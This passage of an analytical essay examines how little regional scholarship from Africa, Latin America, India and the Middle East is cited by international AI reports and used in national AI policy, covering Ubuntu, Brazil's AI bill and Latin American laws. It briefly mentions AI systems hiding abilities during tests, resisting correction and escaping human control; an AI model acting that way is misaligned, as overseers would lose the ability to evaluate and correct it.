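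The country listed for a person isn't always where they work. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. They may know a good deal about AI in Iran and Senegal, but they probably read the same journals as their American colleagues.

The panel's reference list has 386 numbered entries, more than 40 of which repeat earlier ones. The table compares the full list with the sample from the safety report. The last row shows how many entries name a publisher or institution in the four regions, including the two regional journals.

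| | Safety report (sample) | UN panel (full list) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 93 | 386 |
| Title not in English | 0 | 3 |
| Apparently from a regional journal | 0 | 2 |
| Names a publisher or institution in the four regions | 0 | 5 |

The three titles in other languages are a French government page on mental health and two Russian posts about language models. None is in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Persian, Turkish or an Indian language.

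The two articles from regional journals are in English, and neither is about AGI. One discusses human rights and AI in the global South and is in what appears to be an Indian journal. The other reviews national policies for teaching people about AI and has a University of Tehran DOI. The remaining three entries in the last row are a list of research questions from Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in Abu Dhabi, a paper on the Emirati language model Falcon, and a web page for models by the Indian company Sarvam AI.

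Five out of 386 is 1.3 per cent, whereas the regions have 42.5 per cent of the seats. The gap is real but smaller than this, because the list gives authors' names without their employers, which makes the count a minimum for work from the regions. For example, the list includes a study of a chatbot for health workers in Rwanda, which probably has Rwandan authors. The count of regional journals should be nearly complete.

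Several entries about the regions come from elsewhere. The panel's source on how generative AI may affect Latin American jobs is a joint paper by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. Its most alarming example of bad translation is in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where software turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The example comes from a study whose lead author, Hellina Hailu Nigatu, works at the University of California, Berkeley. The panel also states that current AI models exclude and discriminate against many communities and cultures, citing only Stanford University's annual AI Index.

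The African research on the list includes two entries on language technology for African healthcare that have different titles and authors but the same web address. At least one entry must be wrong, so someone has been wrongly credited or denied credit for a paper.

Haste may explain some of this. The panel first met in March 2026 and published in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. People working at that speed cite what they already know and rely on existing surveys. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* several times, so regional work missing from the safety report is likely to be missing from the panel's report too. The two projects also share people. Bengio leads both, and Ludermir and the German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf advised the safety report and sit on the panel.

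Being on the panel gives a member's work a better chance of being cited. Mark Coeckelbergh, the Belgian member, is one of the philosophers whose relational ethics Andrade used in Argentina. The panel cites Coeckelbergh's 2026 article on technology and authoritarianism, but not Andrade.

### Consultation and who it reaches

An earlier UN group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, relied more on consultation. The Secretary-General formed it in October 2023, and its members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed what the United Nations calls extensive global consultations. *Governing AI for Humanity* says that "whole parts of the world have been left out" of international talks on governing AI. Seven countries took part in all seven of the non-UN initiatives it examined, and 118 took part in none.

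Those figures measure government participation, and a country could join all seven initiatives through officials who don't know its philosophers' work. Nobody seems to have counted the report's sources by region, so it is unknown how much regional scholarship the report used.

In 2020, as it drafted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 experts, invited comments online and held regional meetings. Its member states adopted the text in November 2021. The chair of the expert group, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, is a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, so at least one African philosopher had real influence over the draft.

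Reaching others is harder. Organisers of a regional consultation usually need ministries, regulators, companies and campaign groups, because those are the people who will apply the result. An open questionnaire reaches people who already follow AI policy, but a philosopher in Ibadan who writes about personhood may never hear of it, or may not realise her subject is relevant. Someone who does take part usually comments on a draft, after others have decided which questions matter. The UN workshop in Ghana that Gwagwa attended called for African countries to define their own values, but that call doesn't identify those values or who has written well about them.

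An idea can also enter a text without a citation. UNESCO's recommendation lists living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies as a value and describes each person as part of a greater whole, which is close to Ubuntu. But it cites treaties and declarations instead of scholarship, so readers can't tell whether the idea came from Menkiti, Metz, a delegate or no specific source. Counting references would therefore miss any influence African philosophy had, while the resemblance to Ubuntu could lead readers to overestimate it.

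The newest consultation, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in July 2026 and drew about 1,600 written contributions, according to the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The scientific panel has promised to take the outcome into account. With little effort, organisers could make such consultations more useful to researchers by asking each participant to name a few local works that the experts should read.

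### The panel on AGI

One UN-related group, the Council of Presidents, convened a panel specifically on AGI. The council is an association of former presidents of the General Assembly. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, led the panel. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) names eight other experts, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renan Araujo of Brazil and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica.

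The panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. It asked the General Assembly to hold a special session and consider a global observatory to give early warning of dangers, a certification system for safe AGI, a UN convention, and an agency loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later, The Millennium Project (2026) still listed the special session among ideas for discussion.

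The two Latin American members seem to have been chosen for their work in the safety community. Villalobos leads work on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation that published Pandya's essay. Araujo co-wrote a 2024 study of the first government AI safety institutes for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The announcement doesn't explain how the organisers chose either of them, and nothing in it suggests that articles in Brazilian or Costa Rican journals played a part.

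The panel's sources show the same pattern. The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), the Portuguese edition of the report, cites ten works in its main text. Half come from METR, Forethought, Apollo Research or Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. None comes from a regional journal. Karim Beguir, who co-founded the AI company InstaDeep in Tunis, co-wrote one of the ten, a World Economic Forum article on limits that AI should never cross. He reached the list through an international forum, much as Araujo and Villalobos probably reached the panel.

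Relevant regional work did exist. Al-Obaidy had called for a joint international authority over AI in 2024, in Arabic, and Oliveira and Corrêa had argued in English in 2023 that a failure of global coordination could make AGI catastrophic. Citing them would have shown the General Assembly that scholars in Baghdad and Porto Alegre had independently reached similar conclusions, which helps when persuading governments that the worry isn't only American, though it would have added little technical evidence.

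Volunteers translated the report from English. Members of the Millennium Project's Brazilian branch produced the Portuguese version, the co-chair of the Argentine branch provided the Spanish one, and six other translations followed. The same people could presumably have summarised Portuguese and Spanish articles for the panel before it wrote the report.

### What changed in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the summit moved the agenda from AI safety towards the spread of AI and its effects on development. This shift brings the summits closer to the position of Okolo and Asplanato, who put present needs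 first. It may also have reduced interest at the summits in the call by Abungu and his colleagues for poorer countries to prepare for highly capable AI.

The declaration took its guiding principle from a Sanskrit phrase that means "welfare for all, happiness for all". Nyamnjoh's worry about tokenism applies to this phrase as well as to Ubuntu, because the summit's two voluntary commitments for AI companies would be the same without it. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the first, a promise to work together on evidence about how people use AI. The second concerns testing models in more languages. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reports that experts questioned whether the summit could change the course of international governance.

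A new research network may matter more to scholars than the declaration. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network's founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that many Southern countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups could fill the gap. Encode Justice (2025) had already called for the obstacles to such institutes to be studied within six months, and for plans to be carried out within two years.

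The network's first projects cover tests in many languages, harms to women, government purchasing, methods of evaluation and health information systems. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such research can find. In some local languages, the phrase a woman in labour may use to say that her waters have broken literally means that she has thrown away water. A medical chatbot that translates word for word could miss an emergency.

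International reports can easily use this kind of evidence, and it has a way to reach them. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, also sits on the UN's scientific panel. At the launch, he warned that several such networks were starting at once and ought to coordinate. Digital Futures Lab was one of the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*. However, none of the network's first projects is about AGI, so it will probably help engineers who test chatbots more than philosophers who write about superintelligence.

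The summit has had no visible effect on reference lists yet. The 2026 safety report came out about two weeks before the summit, and the UN panel's list, which has two articles from regional journals, came out five months after. Research takes longer than five months to plan and publish, so the panel's later reports will be a better test of the summit's effect.

### Do these reports need technical evidence?

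Defenders of these bodies can reasonably reply that a minister who asks whether an AI system might hide its abilities during a test needs experimental results, which an argument from Mesbah Yazdi's metaphysics can't provide. The most relevant experiments also require expensive computers and access to the best models. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. A fair survey of technical research will cite the four regions less if they publish less of it.

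The sample from the safety report fits this explanation. Its two identifiable papers from the regions are technical, written in English and published where AI researchers look. Language and subject seem to be bigger obstacles to citation than being based in India or the UAE.

However, the regions do publish some technical work. India alone produced about 4 per cent of the AI safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count. If the UN panel's references followed the same proportions, about 16 of the 386 would be Indian. Only two of the five references that name a regional institution or publisher are Indian, but other references may have Indian authors. Someone would have to look up every author's employer to find out whether the list falls short.

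The reply is also only a partial explanation, because the panel cites non-technical sources too. Its list includes news stories, consultants' reports and *Technofeudalism*, a polemic by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. When the panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, it cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That paper analyses the problem of building a system that doesn't resist correction, but it reports no experiments on real AI systems and predates every large language model.

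*Corrigibility* is a good choice because it treats the problem more formally than Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi do in their off-switch example. But the choice also shows that the panel accepts conceptual work. The panel could therefore have compared it with work such as Corrêa's thesis, which is in English and sets out conditions for alignment, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone did.

The panel also lacks help on the subjects where philosophy is strongest. It says evidence about AI's impact on culture, human flourishing and autonomy is still emerging. Surveys can measure whether people feel lonelier or rely more on a chatbot, but to measure autonomy, researchers first have to define it. One definition they could consider is the relational account that Gwagwa and colleagues take from Ubuntu.

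Policy writers who look for regional sources can find some. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a report on AI governance in Africa by the South African firm ALT Advisory and a study of decolonising AI governance in sub-Saharan Africa, as well as papers from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. The UN panel plans to consult outside experts and publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. Its suggested subjects for the briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not AGI, so scholars who write about AGI may have to wait for the next full report.

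## Do governments in the four regions use their own scholars' work?

Scholars whom safety researchers ignore could still influence the law in their own countries. Laws and national strategies are imperfect evidence of that influence because they rarely name the scholars behind an idea. When an article has no visible effect on policy, officials may never have seen it, may have disagreed with it, or may have found nothing in it that they could enact. Better indexes and summaries would help only in the first case.

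### Ubuntu in African AI policy

Many scholars have asked governments to use Ubuntu, so it is a good test of whether governments use their work. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025), of the University of Leeds, searched for the word "Ubuntu" and any distinctly African value in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only African countries that had published one in English. The study also covers several continental documents, including the African Union's strategy, and uses the OECD's ethics guidelines as the standard example of a Western approach.

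The national strategies contain very little local scholarship. Mauritius took its models mainly from OECD countries and set out no ethical framework. Ghana promises to circulate the OECD and UNESCO guidelines. Rwanda promises its own guidelines, but its strategy doesn't indicate that they will draw on Rwandan or other African ethics.

Yilma makes a partial exception for Benin, whose strategy lists "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among the concepts that should guide AI. This is weak evidence of Ubuntu's influence, because the first four also appear together in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, a likelier source for a government document. Yilma supports the link to Ubuntu with a study of "Benin and Yoruba cultures" in Nigerian novels, but the Benin in that title is probably the historic kingdom in Nigeria, not the country.

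The sample also leaves out South Africa, where Ubuntu is best known, because it had no separate AI strategy to study. South Africa did lead work on a continental blueprint funded by the German government, but Yilma found no Ubuntu in it either. Algeria and Senegal are missing because they published only in French. Five strategies are enough to show that Ubuntu is not a standard part of African AI policy, but too few to estimate how often it appears across 55 countries.

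Yilma's explanation is that Ubuntu is too vague for officials and engineers to apply. It means different things to different people, and a developer who reads that "a person is a person through others" still doesn't know what to build. But fairness and transparency are vague too, and governments regularly include them. The OECD had already put those principles into a short list that a ministry could copy, and nobody had done the same for Ubuntu.

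Yilma also mostly tests the proverb rather than the more exact theories built on it. For example, Metz's claim that a machine should prioritise family is clear enough to accept or reject. An official might well reject it, since a public agency that favoured relatives would be corrupt.

Another possible cause is who wrote the strategies. Ministries responsible for digital affairs led the drafting in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda, and senior officials wrote the Mauritian strategy. Yilma suggests that teams with ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics. Such teams would also be more likely to know the literature. If this explanation is right, the drafters were unaware of the scholarship rather than opposed to it.

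### The African Union's strategy

Yilma concludes that only Benin's strategy refers to Ubuntu, even indirectly, but this contradicts an earlier passage in the same article. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) names Ubuntu twice, in a table of African values and in a list of things that AI ethics should respect, with the explanation that it "respects collective community over individuality".

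That description summarizes the scholarship poorly. Segun prefers Metz's version of Ubuntu partly because it can support individual rights, and Gwagwa and colleagues describe a community that helps a person choose a plan of life. Neither simply ranks the community above the individual. Whoever wrote the phrase knew the word "Ubuntu" but probably didn't draw on these papers.

The African Union strategy's footnotes also cite hardly any African research, although the strategy says that such research "does not show up in citations in leading AI journals". None of the 38 footnotes cites an article in an academic journal. Eight refer to UNESCO and three to the consultancies PwC and McKinsey. Only one cites work on an African subject by named researchers, Leo Mutuku and Teg-wende Tinto, who wrote about open data.

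The strategy discusses catastrophic risk only briefly. It asks the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but it doesn't define these risks or discuss AGI. Its list of security threats, which includes cyber-attacks, synthetic media and failures in critical infrastructure, comes from a British government paper. African scholars had written about several of these threats, so the drafters didn't need a foreign source for all of them.

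The African Union wants a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant effect on African societies. This proposal could matter for AGI because the danger of losing control of a system would require reviewing it before anyone builds it. However, the companies most likely to build AGI are in the United States and China, and the strategy gives them no reason to apply. The board would have more power if African governments refused to buy systems it had not reviewed.

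Scholars did take part in person. The strategy's acknowledgements include Rachel Adams, who has written about whether AI can be decolonised and who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works. The strategy also recommends using the African Observatory on Responsible AI for research. In its response to the strategy, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) describes how the observatory could support it and points to gaps in the strategy's treatment of data governance and international partnerships. An African researcher therefore has a better chance of influencing the African Union through an institute that officials consult than through a journal article.

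The team that wrote the African Union's AI strategy had three months and UNESCO's help, so it could be expected to rely on UNESCO's existing publications. Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy* that the strategy followed online consultations with interested groups in April 2024. Ministers adopted the final text in July. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, acknowledges UNESCO's technical and financial support, while the final version mentions only technical support.

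Policy drafters sometimes omit work they know about. Early in 2024, an African Union expert panel published a white paper that recommended defining an African ethics of AI. According to Yilma, the panel's secretariat then helped guide work on the strategy, which dropped that goal and instead promised guidelines "adapted" to Africa. The drafters must have had access to the proposal. They may have disagreed with it or thought that 55 governments could not agree on a definition in time.

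The African Union could still return to AGI while it carries out its AI strategy. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives the implementation period as 2025 to 2030. The Union plans a review in 2027, before the main projects begin in 2028. It also wants to fund fellowships and research chairs on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI. These could pay for African work on AGI if the people awarding them consider the subject relevant.

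### Ideas that return through UNESCO

African philosophy may reach African governments through UNESCO. Part of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation deliberately resembles Ubuntu. Yilma reports that Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the expert group, later wrote that the passage on interconnected societies was meant to include Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the group's 24 members were African, and 46 African states endorsed the recommendation.

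A ministry that adopts the recommendation therefore adopts a little African philosophy without knowing which philosopher it came from. By then the idea has lost most of its content. A hospital cannot use a general statement that people depend on one another to decide whether its chatbot should speak to the patient alone or include the family, which is the sort of question Gwagwa and colleagues try to answer.

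Egypt is an example of how little local thought may remain in a government's AI policy. Its 2023 charter on responsible AI sets out to give the country's own interpretation of guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union, but Yilma finds only the usual principles in it: human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency and safety. Yilma finds no distinctly Egyptian or Arab perspective, although the government's earlier strategy had promised to speak for African and Arab values abroad. The charter would not be expected to draw on Ubuntu, which Metz and others treat as an ethic of sub-Saharan Africa.

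The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors Africa's main human rights treaty, went further than most governments in a 2021 resolution that named Ubuntu and asked states to take African values into account when they regulate AI. According to the African Union strategy, the resolution also calls on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a principle of human rights law. This call for human control comes closer to the problem of AGI than anything in Yilma's account of the five national strategies.

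The resolution is not binding, and a right to human control is not a method for keeping control of a system more capable than its operators. The commission's follow-up study has not yet provided one. Its April 2025 draft mentions Ubuntu but, according to Yilma, leaves African states and other "stakeholders" to work out which values AI systems should contain.

Foreign safety advocates can sometimes reach these institutions directly. At least one contributor to the safety community's forums has helped draft recommendations for the African Commission and for the governments of Chile, Lesotho and Israel. A single submission may matter more where few people send them, so an outsider with a specific proposal could have more influence than a local philosopher who publishes an article but doesn't send it to officials.

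### Brazil's bill and the European model

Brazil has had many chances to use its own experts. In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to help draft AI legislation, and Senate records show that the resulting bill, PL 2338 of 2023, moved through committee alongside seven others. The earliest of these bills dates from 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, but Brazil still adopted Europe's approach to writing an AI law.

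The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, puts strict conditions on others and leaves most alone. Brazil's bill does much the same. A system's level of risk depends on its effects on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Vilela lists four levels, from low to excessive. The highest level, which would be illegal, covers systems that predict crimes and those that select and attack targets without human intervention.

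The bill has moved slowly since the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024:

- Between May and September 2025, a committee of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, held 12 public hearings. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, compiled what outside participants said at 11 of them.
- In May 2026, the Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that the bill was due to return to the Chamber's agenda with a companion bill from the government, which would create a national system for regulating AI.
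- In June, the Chamber's president postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the text was still being written and needed an agreement with the Senate.
- In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would not take place until after the October elections.
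- On 1 October, the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The hearings gave Brazilian experts direct access to the process, and the commission of jurists gave legal scholars even better access. This gave them real influence at home, but mainly to those who know how to write a statute. The debate has also concentrated on well-organised interests. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) describes a discussion in August about protecting journalism and copyright. Newspapers and musicians can specify the clause they want, but the articles by Corrêa and by Furtado and Evangelista do not propose any.

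### What Latin America left out

Other Latin American countries have followed the same European model of risk levels, banned uses, transparency and rights. Of the five below, only Peru had general AI rules in effect by mid-2026.

| Country | Law or bill | Position in 2026 | Closest it comes to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, before the Chamber in October | Ban on autonomous weapons, rules on general-purpose models, reports of serious incidents |
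| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | In force | Ban on autonomous weapons |
| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | Still a bill in mid-2026 | None |
| Colombia | Bill 043/2025 | Still a bill in mid-2026 | None |
| Mexico | Bill for a "traffic light" of risks | Still a bill in mid-2026 | None |

None of the five has a provision on losing control of an AI system. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover this risk, because it only prohibits people from using a machine to kill without a human decision. The standard argument for AGI risk concerns a machine that pursues aims nobody gave it, and that machine might begin as an office assistant rather than a weapon.

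A closer provision in the European law puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control as a risk to assess. ORCG helped draw up that code, so the expertise was available in Spanish.

Timing explains part of the omission. Peru passed its law in 2023, and Brazil's senators introduced their bill the same year, before the EU had settled its rules for the most capable models. Brazil later added provisions on general-purpose models and "systemic risk" to the bill. Unlike the EU's rules, the bill has no threshold based on computing power and doesn't define systemic risk by what a model can do.

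Lawmakers may also have decided that such rules would achieve little. No company in the region builds the most advanced models, and a developer in California could withdraw a product from Peru more easily than from Europe. Even the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. But countries without leading laboratories can require foreign companies to report serious incidents, or make safety tests a condition of government contracts. Companies would find it harder to ignore a group of Latin American countries that asked for the same tests than a single country.

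Copying Europe also shows that officials care less about where a law comes from than whether it is ready to use. The EU offered definitions, penalties and a supervisory structure in a single document. Asplanato wants Latin American governments to adapt the same Act to their own capacities, but he gave them an agenda rather than a statute. His advice resembles these bills, but most of them predate his paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

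### A safety institute for Brazil

Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". CEBRI works on international relations, and ITS Rio on technology and society. The institute would give technical advice but would not regulate companies. Its designers adapted the model of the British and American safety institutes for a country that mostly uses advanced AI built elsewhere.

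Such an institute could test foreign models in Portuguese before ministries bought them, building on MiJaBench from the Federal University of Goiás. It would be less able to investigate loss of control, because that may require access to models before their release, which an adviser without legal powers can only request.

Brazil said at the 2025 Paris summit that it would create a safety institute focused on environmental uses of AI, but the proposal has neither a budget nor a legal mandate. PL 2338, Brazil's AI bill, could have supplied both but doesn't. As of mid-2026, no Latin American government was running a safety institute. Brazil's would give researchers such as Corrêa a place to turn theories of alignment into tests.

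### India and the Middle East

Balaraman Ravindran, now a member of the UN's scientific panel, chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, which the government published in November 2025. The guidelines include loss of control among the risks of AI, and recommend relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a general AI act. The government's safety institute is meant to be a hub for researchers at several universities.

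Indian computer scientists therefore have much more access than the African philosophers whose work Yilma looked for. Not everyone who writes about AGI in India has that access. The defence institute's brief on the Brahmastra appeared in 2026, too late to affect the guidelines, and its main proposal is an international inspection body that India could not create alone.

Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates also have national AI strategies, and Yilma's method would work well on them, but a researcher would have to search for ideas other than Ubuntu. In Turkey these could include Dönmez's distinction between calculating intelligence and wisdom, and in Iran the question of whether a machine can be an agent at all. A mention of "wisdom" would count as evidence only if there were some sign that it came from a philosopher.

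### What could a government enact?

Some of the regional scholarship would be hard for ministers to use even if they read it. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi, for example, recommend caution without saying what a cautious government should do. Eslami and Geraei's argument does support a legal rule that people must answer for the harm a machine causes. But a legislature can adopt that rule for practical reasons without taking a position on Islamic metaphysics, so its adoption would not by itself show that anyone had read their work.

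To tell whether a government disagreed with its scholars or didn't know their work, researchers could compare successive drafts, read the submissions to public consultations and interview the officials who wrote the final text. Brazil is a good place to start because there is a record of its hearings. If no scholar of AGI spoke or sent a proposal, lawmakers probably never heard their arguments. If someone did propose a clause on loss of control, its absence from the next draft would be evidence that lawmakers chose to leave it out.

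The findings of Banerjee and colleagues on requests in mixed Hindi and English are much easier to turn into policy. A ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until the supplier had tested it in the languages, and mixtures of languages, that citizens use. The African Union's strategy already calls for standards on government purchases of AI, and those standards could include such a test without a new law on AGI.
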